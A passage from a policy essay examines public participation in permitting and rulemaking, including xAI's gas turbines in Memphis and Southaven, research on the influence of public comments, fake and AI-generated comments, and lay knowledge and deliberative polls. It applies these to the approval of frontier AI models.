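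The Clean Air Act gives residents some of the strongest rights to be heard on permits. The United States Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality* (2013) covers large new sources of pollution in areas that meet federal air standards. It provides for "informed public participation" and requires a hearing where people can comment on the project's effect on the air, the alternatives and the pollution controls. Under *42 USC 7607*, companies can ask the EPA to keep trade secrets confidential, but not emission data. California's SB 53 also protects an AI developer's trade secrets, but makes no such exception for test results.

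Residents near Memphis have used these rights against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

### Memphis: 35 turbines, 15 on the application

In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in Memphis. Officials had negotiated with the company in private for months, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents opponents of the project. Soon afterwards xAI began installing gas turbines to generate electricity, and residents noticed. When the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for its records on the site, the department had no permit applications or meeting notes.

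The center's lawyers then used satellite images to count at least 18 turbines. A source close to xAI had told a newspaper that the company could run them for 364 days without a permit, apparently relying on an exemption for some portable engines. The lawyers replied in Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024) that the exemption didn't cover turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour. They could identify four of the turbines from the edge of the property. The manufacturer's data sheet listed an output of 16,000 kilowatts and a fuel use of 9,630 Btu per kilowatt-hour. That is about 154 million Btu an hour, or 15 times the limit.

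They worked this out without xAI's help. But they couldn't confirm the make of the 14 smaller turbines, so they could only estimate that these also exceeded the limit.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Hardiman's *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution* reports that the public learned of this when The Daily Memphian obtained the application. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. After the mayor said only 15 were running, the center flew over again with a thermal camera and found 33 giving off significant heat. "We shouldn't have to do a flyover for communities to find out," one of its lawyers said in the center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

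The county commission asked the health department to hold a hearing before deciding, the Memphis Flyer reported. Hundreds of people came on April 25, and the law center says every speaker opposed the permit. By June the department had received 1,700 comments, according to Fortune (2025). The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (2025) urged the department to refuse the permit because of "previously undisclosed" turbines. SACE, a clean-energy group, pointed out that the permit would let 15 turbines, with a capacity of nearly 250 megawatts, run all day and all year. The Greater Memphis Chamber, by contrast, described the same turbines as emergency backup.

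The department approved the permit on July 2, saying it had "carefully reviewed all public comments". It required equipment that should cut nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million, against a federal limit of 25, according to the Tri-State Defender. But it treated two of the main objections as outside its decision. It said that the temporary turbines weren't part of the application, and that the excessive pollution already in the neighbourhood was not a legal basis for refusing a lawful permit (as quoted by the Memphis Flyer). The department's director, Michelle Taylor, had earlier said that a permit shows only that an application "meets the legal requirement to pollute the environment" (Dries, *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*).

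xAI removed the 20 extra turbines. The law center links this to its warning on June 17 that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, would sue. But the chamber had already said, shortly after the comment period ended, that some of the temporary turbines would be removed. The threat of a lawsuit may have sped up a removal that xAI was already planning.

The NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six to one in December 2025. According to the Tri-State Defender, the health department's lawyer told the board that the EPA had said temporary turbines didn't need permits, and xAI's lawyer called the law "clear as mud". The law center reports that a month later the EPA stated in a revised rule that even portable turbines need permits. This supported the legal argument the objectors had made in August 2024, but the turbines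 were already gone.

Outside the permit process, the city council set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods closest to the company's sites, after months of campaigning by community groups.

### Southaven: the regulator knew first

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply the company's second Memphis data centre. That month xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its turbines. The department replied that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary", and it did not require a permit. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which attaches emails as exhibits, xAI's consultants kept the department informed as the number of turbines grew from three in August to 27 in December. The neighbours got no such updates. In November they started complaining about the noise, which the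 law center calls the first public sign that the plant was running.

In January 2026 the company applied to install 41 permanent turbines. About 30 people spoke at a hearing in Southaven on February 17, and the Tri-State Defender (2026) reports that all of them feared the pollution, opposed the application or wanted the existing turbines shut down. On March 5 the department announced by email that the state's permit board would decide on March 10, according to a letter of protest from the NAACP (2026). March 10 was an election day, and the meeting was in Jackson, nearly three hours away.

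The board approved the permit unanimously, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The decision took eight weeks, although the Clean Air Act allows up to a year. The head of the department's air division told Our Tupelo (2026) that state and EPA staff had thoroughly checked the pollution modelling, and that the area would still meet national standards. Opponents appealed, partly because the permit didn't require xAI to obtain offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other nearby sources. The NAACP argues that state rules required them because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard. The board can't answer this objection just by saying that it read the comments.

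The Clean Air Act also lets people sue a polluter directly, even if the regulator is content. The NAACP sued in April over the 27 turbines that had no permit. It estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a new plant to count as a major source. One of its members, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs at night.

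The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security because the Pentagon uses a version of xAI's model, Grok. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, writing that she did not consider those security concerns "relevant" (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026)).

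Residents were still breathing the exhaust, though. Brown had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continued. There were now 69 turbines, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), and the state had let some run five months beyond the original 12 months. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, but Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that this could take at least a year.

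In both places the comments had little visible effect on the approval. South Carolina offers a slightly more hopeful example. The state's Department of Environmental Services moved a June 2026 hearing on a data centre in Spartanburg to a large auditorium and extended the comment period because of high public interest, according to the transcript in its *Public Hearing Valara Holdings High Performance Compute Center* (2026). It had earlier added a formaldehyde test to the project's permit conditions, though it isn't clear that comments were the reason.

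### Confidentiality agreements

In many places, officials sign agreements with the company to keep a project secret. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they studied. An agreement may cover the operator's name, the power demand or the water use. The company also often applies through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

Developers say that publicity would drive up land prices and tell competitors where they are expanding. Officials worry that the company will choose a quieter town and they will lose the tax revenue. ProPublica reports that the Memphis chamber of commerce believed xAI's $12 billion investment would transform a shrinking city. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a land purchase quiet until the sale, but they are much weaker once the company applies for a permit. They hardly justify keeping a data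 centre's water use from residents.

In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from getting Google's water figures, which the city called a trade secret. While the case was pending, the city council approved a deal to supply water for new Google data centres. The city dropped the case in December 2022, and the figures showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public could not use these figures to judge the deal until a year after the council had approved it.

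Disclosure came sooner in Tucson, Arizona. County officials had signed a confidentiality agreement about a data centre called Project Blue, and in June 2025 the county approved the sale and rezoning of the land without naming the operator. In July a local news site, Arizona Luminaria, reported that it was Amazon Web Services. The project still needed the city to annex the site and supply it with water. After crowded meetings about water and power, the city council unanimously refused in August. The developer then pursued an air-cooled version outside the city that would use far less water. Learning the operator's name was probably not decisive by itself, but people had learned enough about the project to oppose it while the council could still refuse.

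Legislators in several states have proposed banning agreements that stop officials from discussing planned data centres. A ban would let officials talk, but it wouldn't require anyone to publish a data centre's expected power and water use. A law that made the company file those figures with its application would be more useful to someone preparing a comment.

### Voters set their own rules

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites another tracker that counted about 46 measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Many of the successful measures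 set a limit on power demand, typically 25 megawatts, or a pause of some months, and some require officials to get voters' approval before a project can go ahead. The Mother Jones article therefore exaggerates in saying that all the successful measures banned data centres or halted planned ones.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. A measure there would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Its organiser said that construction of the data centre began less than a month after residents found out about it (Thornton and Ford, *US midterms*). About three-quarters of voters rejected the measure, after the mayor and the chamber of commerce warned that it would put off other businesses. A councilman also feared that the developer would take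 the site, and its taxes, out of the town.

A vote gives residents power that a comment doesn't, because officials can't ignore the result. But voters generally can't use it to ask for specific changes, such as a better filter on one turbine, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review article adds that existing data centres may gain from the new limits, since they will face less competition.

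### What a turbine permit can't decide

A power permit gives some indication of how much computing a site could do. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips could run 100,000 of them if each used one kilowatt, including cooling. If they were all Nvidia A100s running at their rated speed, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 37 days. So a neighbour with the permit could tell that the site was capable of training a model above that threshold, but not whether anyone planned to, what the model would be able to do, or whether its safeguards worked.

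The model's risks would also not be proper grounds for an authority to refuse the permit. If the health department couldn't take the neighbourhood's existing pollution into account, it could hardly consider whether Grok might help someone attack a hospital. Tennessee held a separate hearing on a plant to recycle wastewater at the Memphis site, but that was about water (Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation, 2025). Even if a permit were refused, the company could train the model somewhere else. Most people at these hearings came because of the air they breathe, although a model might harm people far beyond Memphis.

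The residents could show that the mayor was wrong because they could hear the turbines, photograph them from a plane and look up the data sheet. People worried about a model usually have no comparable evidence, because outsiders can't see a company train a model or use it internally. They would depend much more on what the company tells the authority, and in Southaven the authority had that information months before the neighbours did. If the European Commission announced each notice of a new model it receives under the AI Act, outsiders would at least know when to start asking questions.

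## Do public comments change decisions, and does technical content matter?

The hearings on xAI's turbines drew hundreds of people but had little visible effect on the permits. Researchers have studied the effect of comments much more thoroughly in federal rulemaking, because agencies usually publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. Rules often change after people comment, mostly in their details. Technically or legally sophisticated comments tend to be more successful. It is much harder to show that the comments caused the changes.

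### Whose requests agencies grant

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Readers recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule had moved that way. Rules tended to move in the direction businesses wanted, especially when businesses made up a large share of the commenters. Other commenters had no comparable influence.

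Many of the changes agencies make are modest. According to *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They acted on more than half of the requests to clarify wording, but on significantly fewer of the requests to change the substance.

Agencies also discuss many comments without acting on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments so that the rule will survive a lawsuit. A commenter cited in a final rule may therefore have had no influence on it.

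Cuéllar (2005), in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, examined thousands of comments on three rules on financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. He rated each comment's sophistication with a short checklist, which included whether the writer proposed a specific change. Agencies were more likely to accept suggestions from sophisticated comments, even after he allowed for who had sent them. Comments from ordinary people were much less sophisticated than those from interest groups, but nearly always raised concerns that the agency was legally supposed to consider. Sophisticated comments may succeed partly because they ask for different things, since a bank's lawyers know which requests an agency can easily grant.

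The privacy rule concerned investigators' access to bank records after the attacks of September 11. According to Cuéllar's 2004 draft, more than 70% of the comments came from individuals worried about their privacy. The Treasury did not mention privacy when it explained the final rule, but it made administrative changes in response to financial firms. People can have a view on how much privacy to give up for security without understanding banking software, so these comments did not fail for lack of technical evidence.

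### Meetings before the comment period

By the time an agency publishes a proposal, its staff may have been talking to industry for years. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) counted these contacts for 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building or coke ovens. Before proposing a rule, the EPA logged an average of 178 contacts with outside groups, including about 170 with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Roughly half of the industry contacts were informal, such as calls and meetings, and the rest came from the EPA's formal requests for information.

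The EPA talked to the companies because it needed to know how their plants worked, but companies could use these conversations to shape the proposal. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, full of technical data, and giving it to the EPA well before the agency started writing its own. Public interest groups don't receive the EPA's requests for information, so they may not know that the agency is working on a rule.

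Industry also sent 81% of the formal comments, compared with 57% in Yackee and Yackee's sample. Public interest groups sent 4% and did not comment at all on more than half of the rules. The EPA typically identified 22 significant issues in the comments and changed the rule on 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule. The agency turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

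The figures on changes are less reliable than those on contacts. The EPA generally didn't say which commenter had asked for a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry was behind every change that weakened a rule. They couldn't reliably tell large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed about which changes favoured public interest groups. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected industry to bargain. Counting logged phone calls takes much less judgment, although the EPA didn't have to log calls and probably missed some.

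### Why a change after a comment proves little

Most of these studies compare what commenters asked for with how the rule changed, which doesn't show what the agency would have done without the comments. Its staff may have noticed the same problem, or the White House may have asked for the change. Groups may also campaign mainly where they already expect to win, a possibility that *Policy Influence* raises about public pressure campaigns. The comparison can also miss influence. If a company persuades an agency before the proposal, the agency has no reason to change the rule afterwards, and the company appears to have had no effect.

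The air pollution study illustrates this problem. The EPA more often weakened rules that drew more industry comments, with a correlation of 0.56. But it also more often weakened rules that drew more comments from public interest groups, which were unlikely to be asking for weaker rules. More contentious rules probably attracted more comments from everyone and went through more changes.

This can mislead. Suppose an agency makes two rules, each with 100 requirements, and ignores the comments on both. It revises 80 requirements in the contentious rule and 40 in the quiet one.

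| Rule | Requirements with comments | Revised | Requirements without comments | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Quiet | 10 | 4 (40%) | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| Both together | 60 | 44 (73%) | 140 | 76 (54%) |

Within each rule, commenting made no difference to the chance of a revision. It was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance only when the rules were combined.

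Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found a somewhat similar pattern in real rules. They studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings, using language models to help split the rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and match each obligation with the comments that addressed it. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for obligations with at least five commenters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no difference.

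Commenters' support or opposition also made little difference to whether the EPA revised an obligation. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no comment in the sample had addressed.

That last result may understate how much comments matter. More than half of all EPA comments in Fan and Yao's wider collection consisted only of an attached file, and many organisations send their detailed submissions this way. The analysis included only 1,634 attachments, so it could have missed technical comments on some of the obligations that seemed to have none.

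The language models' matches agreed well with human judgments. A simpler program that used similarity of wording to classify revisions as substantive or not did badly. This isn't surprising, because changing a deadline from 30 days to 90 alters one number but may matter a great deal to the company that has to meet it.

### Why data carries more weight

*The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025) explains that an agency making a rule must respond to significant comments. A comment that identifies an error in a test gives a judge something specific to look for in the agency's response, as Ralph Striker's calculations about cement dust did. A comment that a risk isn't worth taking is harder to use in court, because Congress has often left that judgment to the agency. Wagner and colleagues therefore expect agencies to be especially willing to change rules in response to technical comments.

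A detailed comment can also preserve the right to raise an issue in court. In *Mossville Environmental Action Now v. EPA* (2004), public interest groups could not argue several points because they had not filed written comments on them. They tried to rely on comments from state governments, but the D.C. Circuit found these too vague to have alerted the EPA to those points.

Agencies also want data for their own purposes. The EPA advises commenters to support their views with technical information and explain their assumptions. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but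 was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party. The quality of a comment may therefore sometimes matter more than the political power of the person who sent it.

This preference is reasonable, but it favours whoever can produce the data. A factory owner can measure chimney emissions and choose which measurements to send, while a neighbour may find mistakes only in the measurements they have seen.

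Tran and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that companies dominate AI policy in this way. They examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The researchers conclude that comments alone are probably not how companies gain an information advantage over regulators.

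However, counting citations doesn't measure who has the most important information. If a developer reports that its unreleased model failed 3 of 200 safety tests, it has no published source to cite, yet that result could matter more to the decision than 20 academic papers. The developer could also share the result with officials in a private meeting, where the study would not count it.

### What a million signatures are worth

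Most comments don't contain data. According to *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking*, 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the 48 million comments on proposed rules submitted through the government's main comment website. A few public interest groups, which typically ask supporters to send a prepared text, mobilised most of these.

Mass comment campaigns rarely seem to change much. In 2003 the FCC planned to let companies own more of the broadcasters in a local market. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson 2011) reports that more than a million people commented, 99.9% of them against the plan, and that the FCC went ahead anyway. *Lost in the Flood* (Balla, Beck, et al.) covers more than 1,000 mass campaigns on EPA rules. The EPA acknowledged campaigns in its responses, but less often than it cited other comments. The paper cautions that its data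 can't show definitively whether campaigns directly influenced the rules.

Some scholars think agencies are right not to count comments. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical comments usually add nothing beyond a single copy, and that counting them is a terrible way to learn what the public wants. People who answer an email from a campaign group are not a representative sample. But The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021) points out that the APA invites people to submit "views" as well as data, and that agencies often have to decide questions of value.

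Mendelson suggests that a large number of comments on a question of value could at least prompt an agency to investigate further. This is a sensible compromise. If 200,000 people objected to an authority's view of how many deaths make a risk catastrophic, the authority could commission a proper survey or convene a panel of citizens without having to treat the comments as votes.

### Fake and machine-written comments

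Counting comments is even less useful when many of the commenters aren't real. In 2017 the FCC took comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) reports that the FCC received almost 22 million comments by the official deadline, and only about 6% of them were unique.

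New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

Most of the fakes were easy to recognise because they repeated the same text. Fakes written by language models are much less likely to do so. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the early model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal government. His comments made up more than half of those the government received on the proposal. When he asked people to tell his comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss told the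 government what he had done so that it could disregard his comments.

Political consultants now use similar tools. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. A consultant generated many of the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy software. When agency staff contacted some of the supposed senders, several said they had not written. Gas companies and many local officials also opposed the rules, so it isn't clear that the emails changed the result.

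A flood of technical claims would be much harder for an agency to handle than a flood of opinions, which it can cope with fairly well if it ignores the number of comments. Someone could have a language model write 500 different criticisms of a safety test, each with plausible calculations and references. The agency would have to check them because any of them might be significant. A developer's rival could do this to delay an approval, or a developer could do it to bury a genuine objection to its own model.

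Each of the main remedies has a cost for real commenters:

- Software can group near-identical comments so that staff read each text once, as ACUS recommends. But a nurse who adds a sentence about her own hospital to a form letter may disappear into the group.
- An agency could verify each commenter's identity. This would stop people from inventing senders, but could silence an employee of the developer who knows about a problem and is afraid of losing their job. It also wouldn't show who had written the comment.
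- It could filter out short comments. Tran and colleagues did this for their research, dropping attachments of less than two pages, and individuals had sent about 80% of the 10,452 comments they excluded. An agency with the same filter would lose some useful observations from people who simply write briefly.
- It could reject text that a detector classifies as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, though, and a patient who isn't fluent in English may have a perfectly good reason to use a chatbot. Researchers are already developing ways to evaluate such help, including *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on US rules.

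The least harmful remedy is probably to make organisers disclose who paid for a campaign and what software they used. This would burden the consultant rather than the person who signs, although dishonest organisers would ignore the requirement. Agencies should also explain how they verify and display names. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies did this so inconsistently that readers could draw the wrong conclusions about who had commented.

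### When only the developer has the test results

Nearly all of this research concerns general rules, so applying it to the approval of a single AI model is an inference. An approval would probably be faster and more secret than rulemaking, and the agency might have no legal duty to answer comments. These differences would tend to give outsiders less influence than they had in the studies.

The developer would probably have an even greater advantage than the factories had over the EPA. The EPA could compare one coke oven with another and send its own inspectors to measure the smoke. An authority reviewing an unreleased model would have only the developer's test results unless it ran its own tests or hired someone else to run them. The developer's staff would talk to officials throughout the review, while the hospital group from the earlier examples might not know about it.

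The group would therefore do best to send evidence that the developer doesn't have. It could describe how criminals entered its members' networks through the firms that maintain their scanners, or show that one of the developer's earlier models gave working instructions for such an attack.

But the group could not show that the developer had scored its tests wrongly or reported only the best of several attempts. Unless the authority published the number of attempts and failures, officials would find it hard to tell a sophisticated comment from a machine-written one that only sounded sophisticated, and would have little reason to trust the sophisticated one over the developer's account.

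The EPA's contact logs suggest that outsiders need to be involved while officials are still deciding what to ask the company. Public consultation on planned tests, like the EU's on some pesticide studies, would let them take part at that stage. The authority could also publish a log of its meetings with the developer, so that outsiders could at least see how one-sided its contacts had been.

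## What can people without technical training judge, with the evidence and without it?

The hospital group in the earlier examples employs people who understand its networks. Most people a frontier model could affect have no specialist to ask, but they too can take part in a public comment period. In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the EPA, gave three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about environmental risk. The substantive reason is that their judgments can be as sound as those of experts, who may overlook things. The normative reason is that people in a democracy are entitled to a say in what affects them. The instrumental reason is that people accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it.

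The normative reason for public participation would hold even if comments never improved a decision. The instrumental reason is easy to abuse, since an official can hold a hearing just to win acceptance for a choice already made. The substantive reason depends on lay people having something useful to say, so it is the reason most at risk when they lack the evidence.

### Choices that test results don't settle

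People often worry more about a nearby hazardous waste site than about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, although radon is more dangerous. Fiorino (1989), in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, thinks lay people are using different criteria from experts, such as whether a hazard would disrupt a community, and are not being irrational. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, mentions other criteria, including whether people chose to take the risk and whether the authorities have earned their trust.

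If criminals use a frontier model to attack a hospital, the patients may never have used the model or gained anything from it. A test can estimate how likely the attack is, but it can't show whether it's fair to expose the patients to that risk for the benefit of the developer's customers. A patient with no technical training can also say that a model should help doctors read scans but shouldn't tell people on its own that they have cancer.

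Even the choice of how to measure a risk involves judgment. *Science, Values, & Risk* gives the example of American coal mines, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per worker.

Suppose an old AI model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000 and gets 10 million requests a day, which makes 100 harmful answers. Its successor halves that rate to one in 200,000 but gets 40 million requests a day, doubling the daily total to 200. A developer would naturally cite the lower rate, and a commenter needs no technical training to argue that the daily total matters more.

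Margolis argues in his book that lay people often react to a danger they can see without noticing what they would give up by avoiding it. He disputes the idea that they simply weigh a richer set of values than experts do. If he is right, some people who oppose a release would change their minds after learning that the model could also find flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

### What the sheep farmers knew

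Lay people can also know facts that experts don't. The classic example began in May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that officials found lamb from Cumbria, in north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On June 20 the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks.

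The arithmetic behind the three weeks was reasonable. A lamb that eats no more caesium loses about half of what it carries every 12 days, so after 21 days the level would be

1,500 × 0.5^(21/12) ≈ 446 becquerels per kilogram,

which is well below the limit. But government scientists had assumed that the soil would trap the caesium and keep it out of new grass. They relied on research on lowland clay, whereas the hill soils were acidic and rich in organic matter, so the grass kept taking up caesium. The last restrictions ended only in 2012, after 26 years.

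The knowledge that officials ignored was mostly about farming, not soil chemistry. Hill farmers normally brought their lambs down to better pasture for three weeks of fattening and then sold them for slaughter, because they didn't have enough of that pasture to keep them longer. Choosing when to sell took skill, because farmers had to weigh prices against the state of the grass, the spread of disease and the family's need for cash. The official advice to sell later therefore threatened the farmers' only significant income of the year.

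The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s and found that farmers who dealt with uncertainty every day distrusted scientists who expressed none. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne concludes that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their relationship with the institutions that give it. He also found that the farmers could think carefully about how their own knowledge related to the scientists'.

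The farmers couldn't answer every question they raised. Some wondered whether the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear site on the coast below their pastures. This was a sensible question, but nobody had measured radioactivity on the nearby hills before the accident. Farmers later helped monitoring teams take readings from their sheep and discussed the results with them, which Nisbet says gave them back some dignity. Farmers and their unions kept asking how long the restrictions would last, but the restrictions ended only after the authorities calculated how much radiation people would get from eating the lamb. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1.

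Cumbria had a similar experience in 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock. A person interviewed for *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* described officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep, a number they expected from figures that were two years old. A local farmer could probably have explained why the figures didn't match what they found.

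Cynthia Farina, a law professor at Cornell, uses the term "situated knowledge" for what people know because they live or work in the setting a rule would affect. She and her colleagues defend its value in *Knowledge in the People*. In comments on a draft ACUS recommendation about public engagement, Farina (2018) proposed adding "experience and" before "expertise" so that agencies would look for both.

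A hospital receptionist might know that staff read patients' details over the phone whenever the computers fail, and could report this without seeing an evaluation of a frontier model. An attacker who could imitate a doctor's voice would find that practice useful, and the developer's testers may not have thought of it.

An authority would still have to check such claims. Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, question the assumption that more participation always makes better policy. *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations* argues that consultations often collect long lists of concerns without testing the quality of the knowledge behind them, which lets officials substitute quantity for quality. Experience is also a more limited guide to AI than it was to sheep farming. The farmers had kept flocks on those hills for generations, but nobody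 outside the developer has any experience of an unreleased model's new capabilities.

### When values depend on a number

The main objection to this is that people can't sensibly apply their values to a decision until they know how large the risk is. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) acknowledge in *Fear of democracy* that effective risk regulation depends on highly technical information, which strains a society's commitment to making policy through genuine public deliberation.

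Suppose a model would save 10 lives a year by helping hospitals fix their software, but each year there is also a probability p that criminals use it for an attack that kills 200 people. Someone who counts every death equally would accept the model if

200 × p < 10, or p < 5%.

Someone else thinks that deaths among people who never agreed to the risk should count double, and so would accept the model only if 400 × p < 10, or p < 2.5%. Both should approve if p is 0.1% and refuse if it is 20%. Their disagreement about values affects the decision only when p is between 2.5% and 5%. Without an estimate of p, neither can say whether to release the model.

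But they can say how they would answer for each value of p. An authority writing a general rule could use these answers to decide how much risk to allow, without showing commenters anything about a particular model. In a decision on one model, the authority would also have to tell them its estimate of p. If experts put p anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, people would have to decide how cautious to be when nobody knows p, which is again partly a question of values.

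Some scholars therefore want lay people and experts to consider the facts and values together. Laird (1993) argues that highly technical decisions need not be exceptions to democratic practice. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* discusses Harvey Brooks's proposal for lay juries or citizens' commissions. Their members would have time to study the issue and question experts, away from lobbyists and the press. But Brooks would have consulted them only on selected issues.

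### Juries, polls and a pair of reactors

Denmark's Board of Technology began to hold consensus conferences in 1987. For a typical panel, the organisers chose about 15 lay volunteers to get a mix of ages, jobs and education. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. It then questioned experts in public over several days and wrote a report. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but not its conclusions.

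The first Danish conference dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. The panel opposed public money for genetically modifying animals, and parliament left such work out of its first biotechnology research programme. Politicians may have had doubts of their own, so it's hard to know how much the panel influenced the decision. But a Danish panel chose its own questions, an advantage over FDA advisory committees, which mostly answer questions from the agency.

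A deliberative poll uses a much larger group. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies then invested more in wind power. It is easier to say you would pay more than to do it, but the companies learned something about their customers that an ordinary survey would not have shown.

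In 2017, South Korea used a deliberative poll to help decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel. In an initial survey, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop, and 36% were undecided. A sample of 471 people then studied the arguments of both sides and met for a final weekend. When asked to choose, 59.5% were for finishing and 40.5% for stopping. The government resumed construction and also adopted the participants' preference for relying less on nuclear power in future.

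This case is important for frontier models because ordinary people considered one technical project rather than general principles, and the government did what they recommended. With 471 people chosen at random, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.595 × 0.405 ÷ 471) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the majority. Bias in the briefing could still have affected it, and the two sides did argue over what participants should read.

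In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute asked two citizens' juries of 18 people each to choose between accurate AI systems whose decisions nobody could explain and less accurate ones that came with explanations. After several days with expert witnesses, the jurors tended to favour accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys with patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The regulator drew on their views in its guidance for organisations.

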